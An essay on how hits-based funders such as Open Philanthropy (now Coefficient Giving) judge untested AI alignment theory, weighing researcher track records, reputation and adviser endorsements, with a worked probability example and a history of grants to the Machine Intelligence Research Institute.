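# Trust in Researcher Reputation in Hits-Based Funding of Alignment Theory

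## How a hits-based funder chooses grants, and why alignment theory is hard to judge

In hits-based giving, a funder looks for the charitable grants with the highest expected value and accepts that most may fail if a few succeed on a very large scale. Open Philanthropy, an American funder, set out the approach under that name in 2016. It has since renamed itself Coefficient Giving. In an article for the Stanford Social Innovation Review, its chief executive, Alexander Berger, wrote that it had given more than $4 billion.

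Open Philanthropy supports research on AI alignment, among other causes. Its *Request for proposals for projects in AI alignment* defines alignment as the problem of creating AI systems that are more capable than their designers and still reliably try to do what the designers intended. Some of this research is theory, and some of the theory is untested, meaning that no experiment or application yet shows whether it serves its purpose.

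A funder that wants to support untested theory has no results to go by, so it tends to look at the researcher. It may examine the researcher's track record, meaning what they have demonstrably achieved. It may also rely on their reputation, meaning what other people believe about their ability, which may or may not match the track record. Often it also defers to an adviser, adopting the adviser's judgement without checking the reasons for it. Whether this is a sensible way to spend money depends on how well achievement in one field predicts success in another where nobody can yet check the answers, and on whether a mistaken judgement gets corrected once several people have deferred to it.

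### Expected value and the case for hits

The expected value of a grant is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. In *Hits-based giving*, Holden Karnofsky (2016), then the funder's executive director, illustrated the idea with two imaginary grants of $1 million. The first would certainly prevent exactly 500 premature deaths. The second would have a 90% chance of accomplishing nothing and a 10% chance of preventing 5,000. Since 0.1 × 5,000 = 500, a funder that cares only about expected value has no reason to prefer the safe grant. If the second grant had a 10% chance of preventing 6,000 deaths instead, that funder should choose it. Karnofsky was willing to support work that was more than 90% likely to fail.

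The example leaves out how slowly such a funder learns. If it makes ten independent risky grants, each with a 10% chance of success, all ten will fail with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. Now suppose the funder was too hopeful and the true chance of success is 5%. Each grant would then prevent an expected 250 deaths, half as many as the safe alternative, and all ten would fail about 60% of the time. Ten failures in a row are quite likely either way, so they give the funder little evidence about whether its estimate was too high. Berger accepts in the Stanford Social Innovation Review that hits-based funders learn little along the way, but he thinks the enormous upside of their grants, especially those against global catastrophes, can more than make up for it.

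For many grants, a funder can estimate the return by breaking it into parts. Coefficient Giving's page *Cost-Effectiveness*, which deals mostly with health and wellbeing, gives a minimum return of about 2,000 units of value per dollar, where one unit is the benefit of giving a dollar to someone who earns $50,000 a year. A near-certain return of 3,000 meets that minimum, and so does a 10% chance of 30,000. In one example, a grant of $350,000 supports a low-cost scanner for lead in paint. Regulators would have to validate the scanner, use it in countries with a serious lead problem, and then get lead out of the paint market. Staff assign a probability to each step, multiply the probabilities, and use the result to estimate a return of about 6,500 units per dollar. Nobody can do this for a theorem about idealised reasoners, because the steps from the theorem to a safer machine are unknown. When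 a grant is hard to model, Coefficient Giving may skip the full calculation and consider other factors, including qualitative ones such as the grantee's leadership and the advice of experts.

Karnofsky gave three reasons to think that risky grants will often have the higher expected value. The first was history. The Rockefeller Foundation paid for agricultural research that led to the Green Revolution, which many people credit with saving over a billion lives. According to one historian, Katharine McCormick was the sole funder of crucial early research towards the contraceptive pill. Conservative donors in the United States changed the legal profession by funding long-term legal projects whose success they could not predict. The second reason was comparative advantage. Philanthropists have less money than governments or investors, but they need neither a profit nor wide public approval, so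 they can fund ideas that are undeveloped, unconventional or slow to produce results. The third was an analogy with venture capital, where a few enormous successes pay for many failures.

The historical argument is the most vivid of these and the easiest to doubt, since people tend to hear about the donors who succeeded. Karnofsky raised the possibility of survivorship bias himself, in a footnote. He answered that the examples come from a small pool, because each of these donors would probably have appeared on a fairly short list of prominent philanthropists interested in the issue. That limits how many failures could have been forgotten, but doesn't establish how many there were. He also chose the cases for the size of their effects, leaving open whether the effects were good. Later that year Wildeford (2016), in *How many hits does hits-based giving get?*, offered $1,500 to anyone who would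 carry out a study to count the hits. The analogy with venture capital has a different weakness, which is that philanthropists have no equivalent of the sale that eventually shows an investor what a stake was worth.

### The rules Karnofsky gave up

Much of the 2016 essay lists rules that seem sensible but that Open Philanthropy would not follow. Karnofsky tested each one by asking whether it would have discouraged the biggest hits imaginable.

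Requiring strong evidence fails the test. Good evidence takes sustained, expensive effort to produce, so it exists mainly in areas where others have already funded work, and a funder that insists on it will rarely be early. Deferring to expert consensus also fails, since changing the consensus might itself be the hit. He still thought it would be a bad sign if no experts agreed with the funder, but where experts disagreed, he thought the funder should be willing to side with particular ones.

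He also gave up on fully justifying grants in writing. Staff who expect to defend a grant in public will avoid a case that rests on diffuse information that is hard to summarise, even when the case is good. The funder therefore had staff argue for a grant in an internal document. After decision-makers approved the basic ideas, different staff rewrote the document for the public.

The last and most uncomfortable of these departures is that Karnofsky declined to put extremely high weight on avoiding conflicts of interest or intellectual bubbles. He lived with friends who shared his interest in effective altruism, the movement that tries to do the most good with given resources, and a recusal rule would have excluded some of the people whose opinions he valued most. As safeguards, he proposed that staff disclose their connections, look hard for counter-arguments, understand the main issues for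 themselves where practical, and consult colleagues without such ties. Even then, he expected that some grants would be strongly supported by many of the funder's friends but interest few people outside that circle, and he thought it would be a mistake to pass them over.

Each of the abandoned rules lets someone outside the circle catch an error made inside it. Without these rules, the people inside have to catch their own errors, and several of the safeguards rely on them to notice their own bias.

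Karnofsky replaced the rules mostly with guidance on whom to trust and how much. He argued that a funder should gain a deep understanding of a cause, either by putting in the work or by forming a high-trust relationship with someone who has. It should keep the number of decision-makers small, because a compromise among many people will probably be defensible but not extraordinary. In 2016 he and Cari Tuna, who with her husband supplies most of the funder's money, signed off on every grant. The aim was to let the best-informed staff member largely determine the strategy for each cause and to reduce scrutiny as trust grew. Karnofsky also argued that a funder should back strong leaders with few or no conditions rather than hire unremarkable people to carry out a plan it likes. It should still ask how important, neglected and tractable a problem is, and imagine both the best and the worst that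 a project could plausibly do.

In Karnofsky's ideal grant, a trusted staff member is very excited about a person whose unusual approach few others appreciate. Karnofsky finds the idea strange, asks how it could fail, and learns that the staff member has already thought about those possibilities. This is a reasonable way to examine the staff member, but Karnofsky examines the idea only through the staff member's account of it.

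He acknowledged that the approach brings a real risk of being overconfident and underinformed, and he tried to distinguish it from arrogance. An arrogant funder is certain, jumps to conclusions and may think that its ends excuse deception or coercion, while a good hits-based funder admits doubt, studies the case against its own ideas and keeps to ordinary ethics. Outsiders can observe these differences, but a funder could do everything a good hits-based funder does and still pick the wrong theory.

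### Backing projects, people or processes

Karnofsky had earlier made a more modest case for trust in people. In *Expert Philanthropy vs. Broad Philanthropy*, Karnofsky (2014) asked how a funder could work in many causes without becoming expert in any. He noted that such a funder can still pick up some signals of quality, such as general reputation and past accomplishments. If perhaps 10% of grants account for 90% of the impact, the funder may do better to search widely with rough signals than narrowly with precise ones.

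In *Projects, People and Processes*, Karnofsky (2017) described three ways for a wealthy donor to delegate, using research on malaria treatments as his example. In project-based giving, a programme officer (the staff member responsible for a cause) finds and explains the research, and the donor judges whether it will work. In people-based giving, the donor knows little about the research and trusts the officer to decide. Process-based giving replaces both judgements with a procedure in which reviewers score every proposal on fixed criteria and a formula combines the scores, much as government science funders do.

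He found fault with all of them. Under the project-based method, the least informed person makes the decision, and officers learn to recommend what they can easily justify. If a procedure decides, applicants learn to game it, and averaging many scores leaves little room for unusual bets. He thought the people-based method was ideal for hits-based giving, but his objections to it are the most serious in the essay. It depends on picking the right people, and he knew of no reliable and reasonably quick way to do that. The only good test seemed to be working with someone for an extended period. Deference also allows arbitrary choices based more on relationships than merit. And a funder that looks for general impressiveness will tend to choose people who have already succeeded in popular fields, when the aim is to find neglected work.

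His remedy was a 50/40/10 rule of thumb. The decision-makers should understand and feel excited about at least 50% of an officer's grants. For another 40%, they should be able to see how someone with more context might find the grants exciting. They would defer entirely on the last 10%, even if they could see no case for those grants, so long as the possible harm was manageable. The decision-makers can keep checking the officer's judgement on the grants they understand, and good judgement there is their reason for accepting the rest.

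The rule is sensible where the hidden tenth resembles the visible half. If an officer's machine learning grants look good, that is some reason to trust another of that officer's machine learning grants, but a weaker reason to trust a grant for a kind of mathematics that nobody at the funder can follow. Karnofsky recognized this difficulty, at least for values, when he noted that a person may represent the funder well in one area and poorly in another. The same pattern appears when officers decide how far to trust researchers, where the plan was also to understand enough to extrapolate the rest.

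### Why alignment theory is hard to judge

Much alignment research is no harder to evaluate than other science. If someone proposes a method for detecting deception in a language model, others can test it on one. In *Can we safely automate alignment research* (2025), Joe Carlsmith sorts alignment research by how it can be evaluated. Experiments can settle some questions, and formal methods such as proof can settle others. He calls the rest, where neither helps much, conceptual research.

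Agent foundations is an awkward case because it is full of proofs. It is mathematical research on how an ideal reasoner or decision-maker would work, pursued as a basis for aligning AI. In *Agent foundations*, Altair (2025) describes his own work as reading mathematics books, thinking, and trying to formulate and prove theorems. He has never thought he needed an experiment. The powerful agents he wants to understand do not exist yet, would be too dangerous to build for a test, and in his view differ from present AI models in the respect that matters. He cites the theory of computation as a precedent. Alan Turing ran no experiments when he worked out in 1936 what computers can and cannot do, and people developed much of the theory of quantum computing before anyone had a quantum computer.

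An anonymous reader replied to Altair that for every mathematical model that captures a real system, many similar-looking ones do not, and only testing them against observations can tell them apart. The reader added that people remember the elegant theories that proved useful and forget the rest, and that computation may have been unusually easy to formalise. Humans and existing AI models are both available for study, the reader argued, and a theory of agents that explains neither gives little reason to trust it about future machines. Another reader objected that relativity, information theory and the Turing machine all began in thought, and that a low success rate means little without knowing how valuable the successes are. This objection applies the hits-based argument to a research method. The first reader replied that those theories became credible when scientists tested them.

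The reply matters more to a funder than the dispute about method. Even if Altair is right that thinking is the correct way to proceed, a grant made today still comes before any test.

Proof helps with part of the problem. When Open Philanthropy reviewed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's work in 2016, it considered relevance and progress separately. Relevance is whether solving the problems on a research agenda would help reduce the risks from advanced AI, and progress is how far the researchers have got in solving them. An agenda can do well on one and badly on the other. A competent mathematician can check a proof and say whether it was difficult, which helps in judging progress. Judging relevance requires a view about how people will build future AI systems and what will go wrong with them, and few people have a clear claim to expertise in that.

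Choosing among agendas is therefore itself hard to judge. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", which lack clear evaluation criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Its examples include allocating resources between research directions, which is essentially a grantmaker's job.

### The rewritten principles and untested theory

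Coefficient Giving has since rewritten the 2016 essay as a shorter page, *Hits-Based Giving*. The June 2026 version keeps the two imaginary grants, the Green Revolution and the pill, but replaces the conservative lawyers with the polio vaccine and drops the long defence of bubbles and friendships. Its tone is also more cautious. Karnofsky suspected that much of the best philanthropy fails, whereas the funder now expects many grants to perform about as well as predicted. It suspects that its own models are more often too optimistic than too pessimistic, and treats uncertainty as a practical reason to lean towards safer grants. Staff now forecast the results of their grants and score those forecasts.

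Two of the new principles bear directly on theory. One is to look for people with strong track records, because past performance predicts future results. Coefficient Giving calls this one of its most consistent findings, though it gives no figures there. Its first example of a successful bet is David Baker's laboratory, and Baker was already a leader in protein design when the grants began. His case is better evidence for backing a proven scientist who wants to try new tools on the same problem than for backing one who takes up a new problem.

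The other principle is to fund only grantees with clear goals and legible outputs, as far as possible, and to decline a project if the funder is unsure what success would look like. How much untested theory a funder could support under this rule depends on what counts as success. If a solved problem or a published theorem is enough, agent foundations qualifies easily, but then the rule tests for progress without testing for relevance. If success means a lower risk from advanced AI, hardly any theorist could say what observation would demonstrate it, and the rule, taken strictly, would exclude most of the field.

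In practice the funder remains slightly open to theoretical work. Open Philanthropy's 2025 *Request for Proposals* for technical safety research offered roughly $40 million across 21 research areas. It set a high bar for conceptual work and for entirely new approaches to aligning superintelligent systems. In a footnote, the funder acknowledged that fundamental research often takes many years or even decades to yield usable techniques, far longer than an ordinary grant lasts. In the accompanying guide, now on Coefficient Giving's site, the funder warns applicants who want to study the nature of agency that the topic has historically attracted more intellectual interest than its tractability deserves, and that the funder may lack the expertise to tell useful proposals from misdirected ones. It advises these applicants to apply under a different heading if they can.

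Applicants who persist need a strong track record in "philosophically challenging domains". For the new approaches, the record must come from a difficult domain with limited feedback loops, and the applicant must also show some opportunity for real-world feedback. The funder therefore asks for the most evidence about the applicant where it is least able to judge the work. This requirement is sensible, since a record on similar problems should be more informative than one on easier problems. But it is hard to apply, because limited feedback leaves little evidence of who was right, and a strong record may consist largely of colleagues' opinions.

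The funder closed that call because it wanted the staff time for another method. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a 2026 recruitment post, describes how staff identify a gap in the field, find a strong founder and help that person start an organisation to fill it. The funder expected to direct about $1 billion to AI grants that year from Good Ventures, its main source of money, and a new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first twelve months. Smaller funders reason similarly. In *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* (2026), EA Funds told donors to expect little or nothing from most grants and to rely on an occasional big success. Its new fund replaces one that had made more than 820 grants since 2017, totalling just under $35 million. Those grants averaged about $43,000, so few could have justified the months of study that an unfamiliar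 mathematical theory requires.

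## What a researcher's reputation can and cannot show about an untested theory

A grantmaker who cannot judge the mathematics still has to decide whom to believe. The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked how well anyone in that position can choose. He imagined a novice listening to two people who both claim expertise but contradict each other. The novice either has no opinions about the subject or doesn't trust those opinions enough to use them. Unlike an expert, who can judge a colleague using their own view of the subject, the novice needs some other reason to believe one speaker over the other.

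Goldman defines an expert as someone with a substantial body of true beliefs about a field, well beyond what most people have, and the skill to reach true answers to new questions in it. Goldman also allows a weaker sense of the word, for someone who knows the evidence, the arguments and what leading researchers make of them, but who may be wrong about the main questions. The weaker kind of expertise is fairly easy to recognise in alignment theory, since a well-read outsider can tell whether a researcher knows the literature and the standard objections, but a funder wants the stronger kind.

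Goldman lists five kinds of evidence a novice might have about two experts: the arguments they give, agreement from other experts, third parties' appraisals of them (including formal credentials), signs of interest or bias, and their track records.

### Track records and the eclipse

Goldman thinks track records may be the best of these. But scoring someone's past answers requires knowing the correct ones, and a novice by definition doesn't know them.

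Goldman's solution relies on the fact that outsiders can sometimes check a statement that only experts could judge earlier. He calls the statement esoteric while only experts can tell whether it is true, and exoteric once outsiders can tell too. In 2000, for example, only someone with special training could say whether there would be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe, New Mexico, on April 22, 2130, but on that day anyone in the street there will be able to look up and see. If a person keeps making esoteric statements that later turn out to be right, a novice can infer that this person knows something special, without learning what it is. The same reasoning supports trust in a mechanic whose repairs work.

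A good record is unlikely to come from lucky guesses when each question has many possible answers, and Goldman points out that many expert questions have a huge number. A doctor picks one medicine out of tens of thousands. The engineers who first landed a spacecraft on the moon had to find a workable series of steps among indefinitely many.

Once novices have verified a few experts in this way, they can extend some trust to the people those experts trained or recommend. A reference or a doctorate therefore gives a novice some reason to trust its holder, because outsiders could check the answers of someone earlier in the chain of training and recommendation.

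A record in mathematics meets this standard well. A novice who can't follow the proof of a long-open conjecture can still learn that many people had failed to find one and that mathematicians, or proof-checking software, have accepted this one. It is also very hard to prove a theorem by luck. But novices may not be able to tell whether the theorem is relevant to alignment until people have built the systems it is about. Because relevance is nearly a yes-or-no question, a researcher could also easily pick a relevant agenda by luck. One such success is therefore only weak evidence that the researcher's next agenda will be relevant.

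In *Track Records*, Huang doubts that track records are reliable even when everyone can see and score them. Huang simulated scientists who estimate the bias of a coin. Each scientist sees their own tosses, predicts the next one, and knows everyone's past scores. In one version the scientists use only their own tosses, while in the other they also move towards the opinions of the peers with the best scores. The second community was less accurate on average and worse at recognising its most accurate members. Some of the best early scores were due to luck, and the lucky scientists influenced others before there were enough predictions to tell luck from accuracy. Accuracy improved greatly when everyone waited for 50 tosses before listening to anyone else.

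The coin model is simple, and all its scientists work on the same problem. Huang sets aside cases such as treating success with electric cars as evidence about electric helicopters. But waiting, as a remedy, is a problem for a funder of untested theory, because no predictions about relevance come up for testing during the wait.

### The other four kinds of evidence

Outsiders who cannot check any of an expert's claims can still consider the expert's arguments. Most steps in those arguments take specialist knowledge to assess, so a novice can rarely judge them directly. Goldman suggests judging indirectly, by comparing how experts handle objections. If one expert answers every objection and the other leaves some unanswered, the novice can take this as an inconclusive sign that the first knows more. He warns against giving much weight to quick, polished replies, which a skilled debater can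 produce without expertise.

Judging researchers by how well they argue favors those who have worked on the agenda under debate for years. They will have heard most of the objections and prepared replies, while a critic who works on something else may have spent only an afternoon on the agenda. This method also requires inferring that the person who argues better has more expertise, and that the person with more expertise is more likely to be right. In an untested field, nobody has had the opportunity to confirm the second inference.

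Agreement among experts is worth less than it appears to be, and Goldman shows why with Bayes's rule. Suppose that an adviser endorses 60% of the agendas that would work and 20% of those that would not (the percentages are only for illustration). Her endorsement multiplies the odds that an agenda would work by 60/20, or 3. If a second adviser agrees with her, the funder should multiply the odds again by this ratio:

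P(second endorses | first has endorsed, agenda would work) ÷ P(second endorses | first has endorsed, agenda would not work)

If the second adviser agrees with the first 80% of the time whether or not the agenda would work, the likelihood ratio is 0.8/0.8 = 1 and his agreement adds no evidence. The ratio would also be 1 if he agreed only 40% of the time in both cases, so this can happen even if he isn't a blind follower.

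The novice therefore needs some reason to think that the second adviser would have noticed the first one's mistake. Goldman describes two ways this could happen. The second adviser may have reached his view by a separate route, such as an independent experiment, or he may have checked the first adviser's reasons for faults she had missed and found none. An untested theory has no experiments behind it, so a funder must mostly hope for the second kind of check. Goldman adds that experts in one field often share influences even when neither has influenced the other. This is a serious worry in a small field where most people have read the same few authors and talk to one another.

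Appraisals and credentials depend on the chain of trust described above. A doctorate in logic from a good department is strong evidence that its holder can do logic, because other logicians could check the work. But no department's graduates have been proved right about the relevance of alignment agendas often enough to show that it teaches this judgement well. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen uses the term "cognitive island" for a field that outsiders cannot test.

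Evidence of interests and biases loses the least value when a theory is untested. Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of the studies sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. A funder who doesn't understand the mathematics can still find out who employs an adviser, who shares a house with an applicant and who would lose standing if an agenda failed. A bias that affects a whole field is harder to see. Goldman's example is a research community that habitually exaggerates the strength of its findings to outsiders to attract money. Knowing whom to discount also doesn't help much in choosing among the remaining people, who may be wrong even if they are sincere and disinterested.

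### When experience produces good judgement

A researcher might still have a reliable sense of which problems matter, even if nobody can check it. The psychologist Gary Klein had studied experts with remarkable intuition, such as fire commanders, while Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career demonstrating errors of intuition. They expected to disagree about claims of expert intuition, but they agreed on when to believe them. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) concludes that skilled intuition is the recognition of familiar patterns, and that it develops under two conditions. The environment must be regular enough to offer valid cues, and the person must have had an adequate chance to learn them, through long practice with feedback that is "both rapid and unequivocal".

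Nurses who sense that a newborn has an infection before the blood test confirms it meet both conditions. Experts who make long-term political forecasts do not, and in Philip Tetlock's long study they did no better than untrained newspaper readers. People's confidence is a poor guide to whether they meet the conditions, because they can feel just as sure of an intuition that isn't based on skill.

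Kahneman and Klein, drawing on a review by James Shanteau, list mathematicians among the professions with genuine expertise. This makes sense because trying to prove a lemma often settles within days whether a mathematician's hunch about it was right, and a career contains thousands of such attempts. But Kahneman and Klein also think it normal for expertise to be "fractionated", so that a professional is skilled at some tasks and unskilled at others that look closely related. A financial analyst may be good at predicting how well a company will do but unable to tell whether its shares are cheap. Neither the professional nor an observer can easily see where the skill stops. A theorist could likewise judge lemmas well and relevance badly, and nothing in the theorist's daily work would reveal it.

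Researchers get little feedback on their choice of problem, even where experiments are possible. Chris Olah, a machine learning researcher, notes in *Research Taste Exercises* (2021) that it often takes months to test whether an idea is good, so a researcher gets only a few pieces of feedback a year. He suggests faster substitutes, such as asking a respected mentor to rate a list of ideas from 1 to 10, though he admits that this feedback is generally worse than carrying out the idea. In a field with no results, such ratings are most of the feedback a young theorist can get, and the theorist learns from them how to predict the mentor's opinions. Olah seems aware of this danger, because another of his exercises is to ask how the taste of one's own research community has been wrong over the last few years.

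A recent experiment suggests that these judgements are hard. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), 25 specialists in natural language processing predicted which research idea in each of 45 pairs would score better on a set of benchmarks. A system built on a language model chose correctly 64.4% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing, and beat the specialists by a large margin. The researchers deliberately chose difficult pairs, so the specialists would presumably do better on ordinary ones. Still, the specialists were judging ideas in their own field, with a clear measure of success and results that already existed.

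The same conditions apply to a funder's impressions of people. As a young man, Kahneman used field tests and interviews to assess candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. He felt strongly that he knew each candidate and could predict how they would do. Statistics from the training school showed that his assessments had negligible validity, but the feeling persisted. Shanteau found that personnel selectors were among the professions that performed poorly. An army can check its assessments against later results, but a funder who is convinced after meeting a brilliant theorist may never have such results to check.

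Kahneman and Klein were writing about intuition, and a theorist's step-by-step argument gives others more to examine than a hunch does. But an agenda's relevance depends on a long-term forecast about future AI systems, and that is the sort of judgement Kahneman and Klein's account gives least reason to trust.

### Two probabilities

Relevance and progress can be written as two factors in the chance that a grant succeeds:

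P(success) = P(agenda is relevant) × P(researcher succeeds | agenda is relevant)

Technical talent mainly affects the chance that a researcher would solve an agenda's problems if they are the right ones. Suppose, for illustration, that an agenda has a 10% chance of being relevant, and that a competent mathematician would have a 20% chance of solving its problems while an outstanding one would have a 60% chance. Choosing the outstanding mathematician raises the overall chance of success from 2% to 6%, but no amount of talent could raise it above 10%. The funder could also reach 6% by giving the competent mathematician an agenda with a 30% chance of being relevant.

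The first factor is hard to estimate partly because people support the same agenda for different reasons. *Plausible cases for HRAD work* tries to summarise the public debate about "highly reliable agent designs", a name for work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute that includes decision theory. The post says it isn't clear what the disagreement is about, so it describes several possible worlds, each with its own case for the work and objections to it. Two advisers who both recommend a grant for this work may therefore reject each other's reasons, and a funder who asks only for their recommendations won't find out.

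A good objection to the claim that talent bears mainly on the second factor is that outstanding researchers choose their own problems. Choosing well is a large part of what made them outstanding, so a strong record ought to raise the first factor as well.

*The General Factor Of Correctness* (2015) half-jokingly takes this idea to its extreme. It suggests finding the economists who believed that people had settled the Americas before the Clovis culture, when that view was unpopular, and investing in whatever companies they recommend. If there is a general ability to tell true claims from false ones, people who had it in archaeology should have it in economics too.

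The standard counterexample is Linus Pauling, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist who championed the health benefits of vitamin C although medical experts denied them. *Trespassing Onto Other Experts’ Turf* (Ballantyne and Dunning, 2018) uses him to illustrate what it calls epistemic trespassing, where an expert in one field makes claims beyond their competence in another. *Epistemic Trespassing* (Ballantyne, 2019) argues that the practice is everywhere in interdisciplinary research and that recognising this should make people more modest. One famous case can't show how often good judgement fails to carry over. Pauling's case also differs from that of a mathematician who moves into alignment theory, because medicine had its own experts who could object to his claims, while there are no established experts on whether an alignment agenda is relevant.

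The reply works to the extent that the researcher's earlier choices of problem had a similar goal and that somebody could later tell whether they achieved it. A pure mathematician learns to choose problems that other mathematicians find deep and that lead to further theorems. This is a real skill, but the feedback that develops it is about mathematical interest. In alignment, it could mislead the researcher into choosing the most elegant version of a problem when a clumsier one would matter more. A theorist whose abstract models later proved useful to engineers has a more relevant record, as does one who argued years ahead that AI systems would fail in a particular way and then saw it happen.

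Where no such record exists, a funder can look at how the researcher thinks. *Evaluating expertise* distinguishes a "black box" assessment, based only on the accuracy of an expert's past predictions, from a "clear box" one, based on the properties that make the expert accurate. A clear box assessment does not require a predictive record, and it helps to estimate how far someone's expertise generalises. A funder assessing a theorist this way might ask how they chose their earlier problems, what would persuade them to abandon the present one, and whether they have ever abandoned one for that kind of reason. The answers will be weak evidence, but they are relevant to the factor that talent has little effect on.

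### A worked example

The following calculation shows how much a strong record could be worth to a funder. All its numbers are illustrative.

Suppose 1,000 researchers want funding for untested theory, and 10% of them could succeed, meaning that their agenda is relevant and they would solve enough of it to matter. Of those 100, 60 have a strong record in their earlier field, as do 180 (20%) of the other 900. The funder therefore sees 240 researchers with strong records, 60 of whom could succeed. A strong record raises the probability of success from 10% to 25%.

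Suppose that achievement transfers poorly to the new field, so that only 30% of the people who could succeed there have a strong record from elsewhere. The funder sees 30 + 180 = 210 strong records, and the probability is 30/210, or about 14%. Researchers have measured what happens to scientists who change field, but this halving is only an assumption. If the record carries no information, so that 20% of each group has a strong one, the probability is 20/200, the same 10% the funder started with.

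The funder needs to estimate the payoff from success to use these probabilities in funding decisions. A grant meets the funding threshold if the probability of success multiplied by the payoff exceeds the cost. The table gives the expected return per dollar on a candidate with a strong record, for two assumed payoffs.

| Strong records among those who could succeed, and among the rest | Chance of success | Return if success is worth 8 times the cost | Return if success is worth 12 times the cost |
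|---|---|---|---|
| 60% and 20% | 25% | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| 30% and 20% | 14% | 1.1 | 1.7 |
| 20% and 20% | 10% | 0.8 | 1.2 |

With a payoff of 8 times the cost, the funder has to care whether the record is informative, because the grant passes only if it is. At 12 times, every row passes, so a funder who is badly wrong about transfer will make the same grants as one who is right.

If the payoff is large enough, a researcher doesn't need a strong record to pass. In the middle row, 70 of the 790 researchers without one could succeed, or about 9%, so they also pass at 12 times the cost. In the top row, where a record is most informative, only 40 of the 760 without a strong one could succeed, or about 5%. They fail at 12 times the cost but pass at 20. Open Philanthropy is willing to back work with less than a 10% chance of success, which already implies payoffs of more than 10 times the cost. Coefficient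 Giving's grantees include individual researchers with speculative ideas about some of humanity's biggest risks, and for risks of that size a funder could easily assume a payoff of thousands of times the cost. Nearly any applicant passes under that assumption, and the funder may sincerely praise a researcher's brilliance even though it didn't affect the decision.

A researcher's record matters more when the budget is limited, because the funder must then rank the applicants. If success would be equally valuable for both, an applicant with a 25% chance of success has two and a half times the expected value of one with a 10% chance. But the funder can only guess how valuable each success would be, and overestimating that value by a factor of three for the weaker applicant would put that applicant first.

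The 10% used so far includes the chance that the agenda is relevant. If it covered only the researcher's ability to solve the problems, and one agenda in five was relevant, every probability in the table would fall to a fifth of its value. The payoffs needed to break even would then be 20, 35 and 50 times the cost, and even an excellent record would no longer justify funding at a payoff of 12 times the cost.

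The same arithmetic applies to endorsements. If the probability again starts at 10% and an adviser's approval triples the odds, as in the earlier illustration, one approval raises the probability to 25%. Approval from a second adviser who is just as discerning, and whose errors are independent of the first's, raises it to 50%. If the second adviser is only repeating the first, it stays at 25%. When a grant would be worth three times its cost if it succeeded, a funder who mistakes the repetition for a second opinion will approve a grant it should have turned down.

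## Open Philanthropy's grants to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2012 to 2024

Open Philanthropy's support for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is the best-documented case of a hits-based funder backing untested theory. MIRI, a nonprofit, began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. For years it mainly wrote and spoke about the dangers of advanced AI, and in 2013 it took its present name and turned to mathematical research. Between 2016 and 2020 Open Philanthropy recommended four grants to MIRI totaling about $14.6 million, although most of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers doubted that the research would help. Holden Karnofsky, who led Open Philanthropy when the grants began, had earlier been one of MIRI's most prominent critics.

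### Karnofsky's case against the institute

In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) explained why GiveWell, the charity evaluator he helped run, would not recommend the institute. Its staff hoped to develop a theory of "Friendliness", which would let programmers give a vastly intelligent machine goals that fit human ones. Karnofsky thought a machine built on such a theory would very probably cause a catastrophe, even if 100 of the best-qualified people in the world had checked the argument for its safety, because nobody could test the theory before relying on it. He also thought the institute had overlooked a safer kind of AI, which he called a tool. It would work out the best action and display it, as Google Maps does with a route, while an agent would carry the action out. He thought there was a more than 90% chance that the distinction between friendly and unfriendly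 goals would turn out to be meaningless, irrelevant or unimportant.

Karnofsky had long kept these objections to himself because he believed others were better qualified to judge. The rest of his critique needed no technical knowledge. He cited the theft of about $118,000 from the institute by two former employees in 2009, when its budget was about $541,000. He also complained of a "lack of impressive endorsements". He thought that if the institute argued such important claims well, it should have won over more impressive people.

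In an interview with GiveWell (2011), the institute's representatives named the investor Peter Thiel and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, as supporters. Tallinn had spent several days in the San Francisco Bay Area looking for anyone with a good rebuttal to the institute's ideas and had found nobody. Karnofsky was unconvinced by the support of Thiel and of the inventor Ray Kurzweil. He had watched both men speak, suspected that they disagreed with the institute's specific views, and thought they might support it because they liked its annual conference. He asked for public statements from them endorsing the theory itself. This was a sensible request, since a donation alone doesn't show what the donor approves of about an organisation.

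Karnofsky also wanted the institute to test itself by producing something outsiders could recognise as impressive, such as a commercially viable invention. He was in effect asking for a track record in an adjacent field, because the institute could not have one in its own field.

Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director, conceded much of this in *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute* (2012). He agreed that the institute lacked impressive endorsements and said that, as far as he knew, it "hasn't tried very hard to get them". He thought that commercial products would distract staff from the mission, and that quick feedback was hard to arrange for forecasts 30 years ahead. On the theory, he replied that even a tool would need specialists who could foresee what a mathematical design would do to the things humans value. He also quoted his colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had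 listed AI researchers and futurists who each had a favourite solution to the problem, none of whom had proposed tools.

Muehlhauser's admission weakens the argument from missing endorsements more than he seems to have noticed. The lack of endorsements would be informative if many experts had heard the institute's case and rejected it. But if the institute had hardly asked, experts might simply never have thought about the question.

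### Why Karnofsky changed his mind

Karnofsky later reached a similar conclusion in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* (2016). He recalled that he had treated the lack of endorsements as the "most important data point" about the institute. He had assumed that every important topic has a community of credentialled experts, so if the experts on AI didn't endorse the institute's arguments, they probably had strong objections they hadn't bothered to publish. When friends in technical fields found the idea of tool AI intuitive, he guessed that this idea was the unpublished objection.

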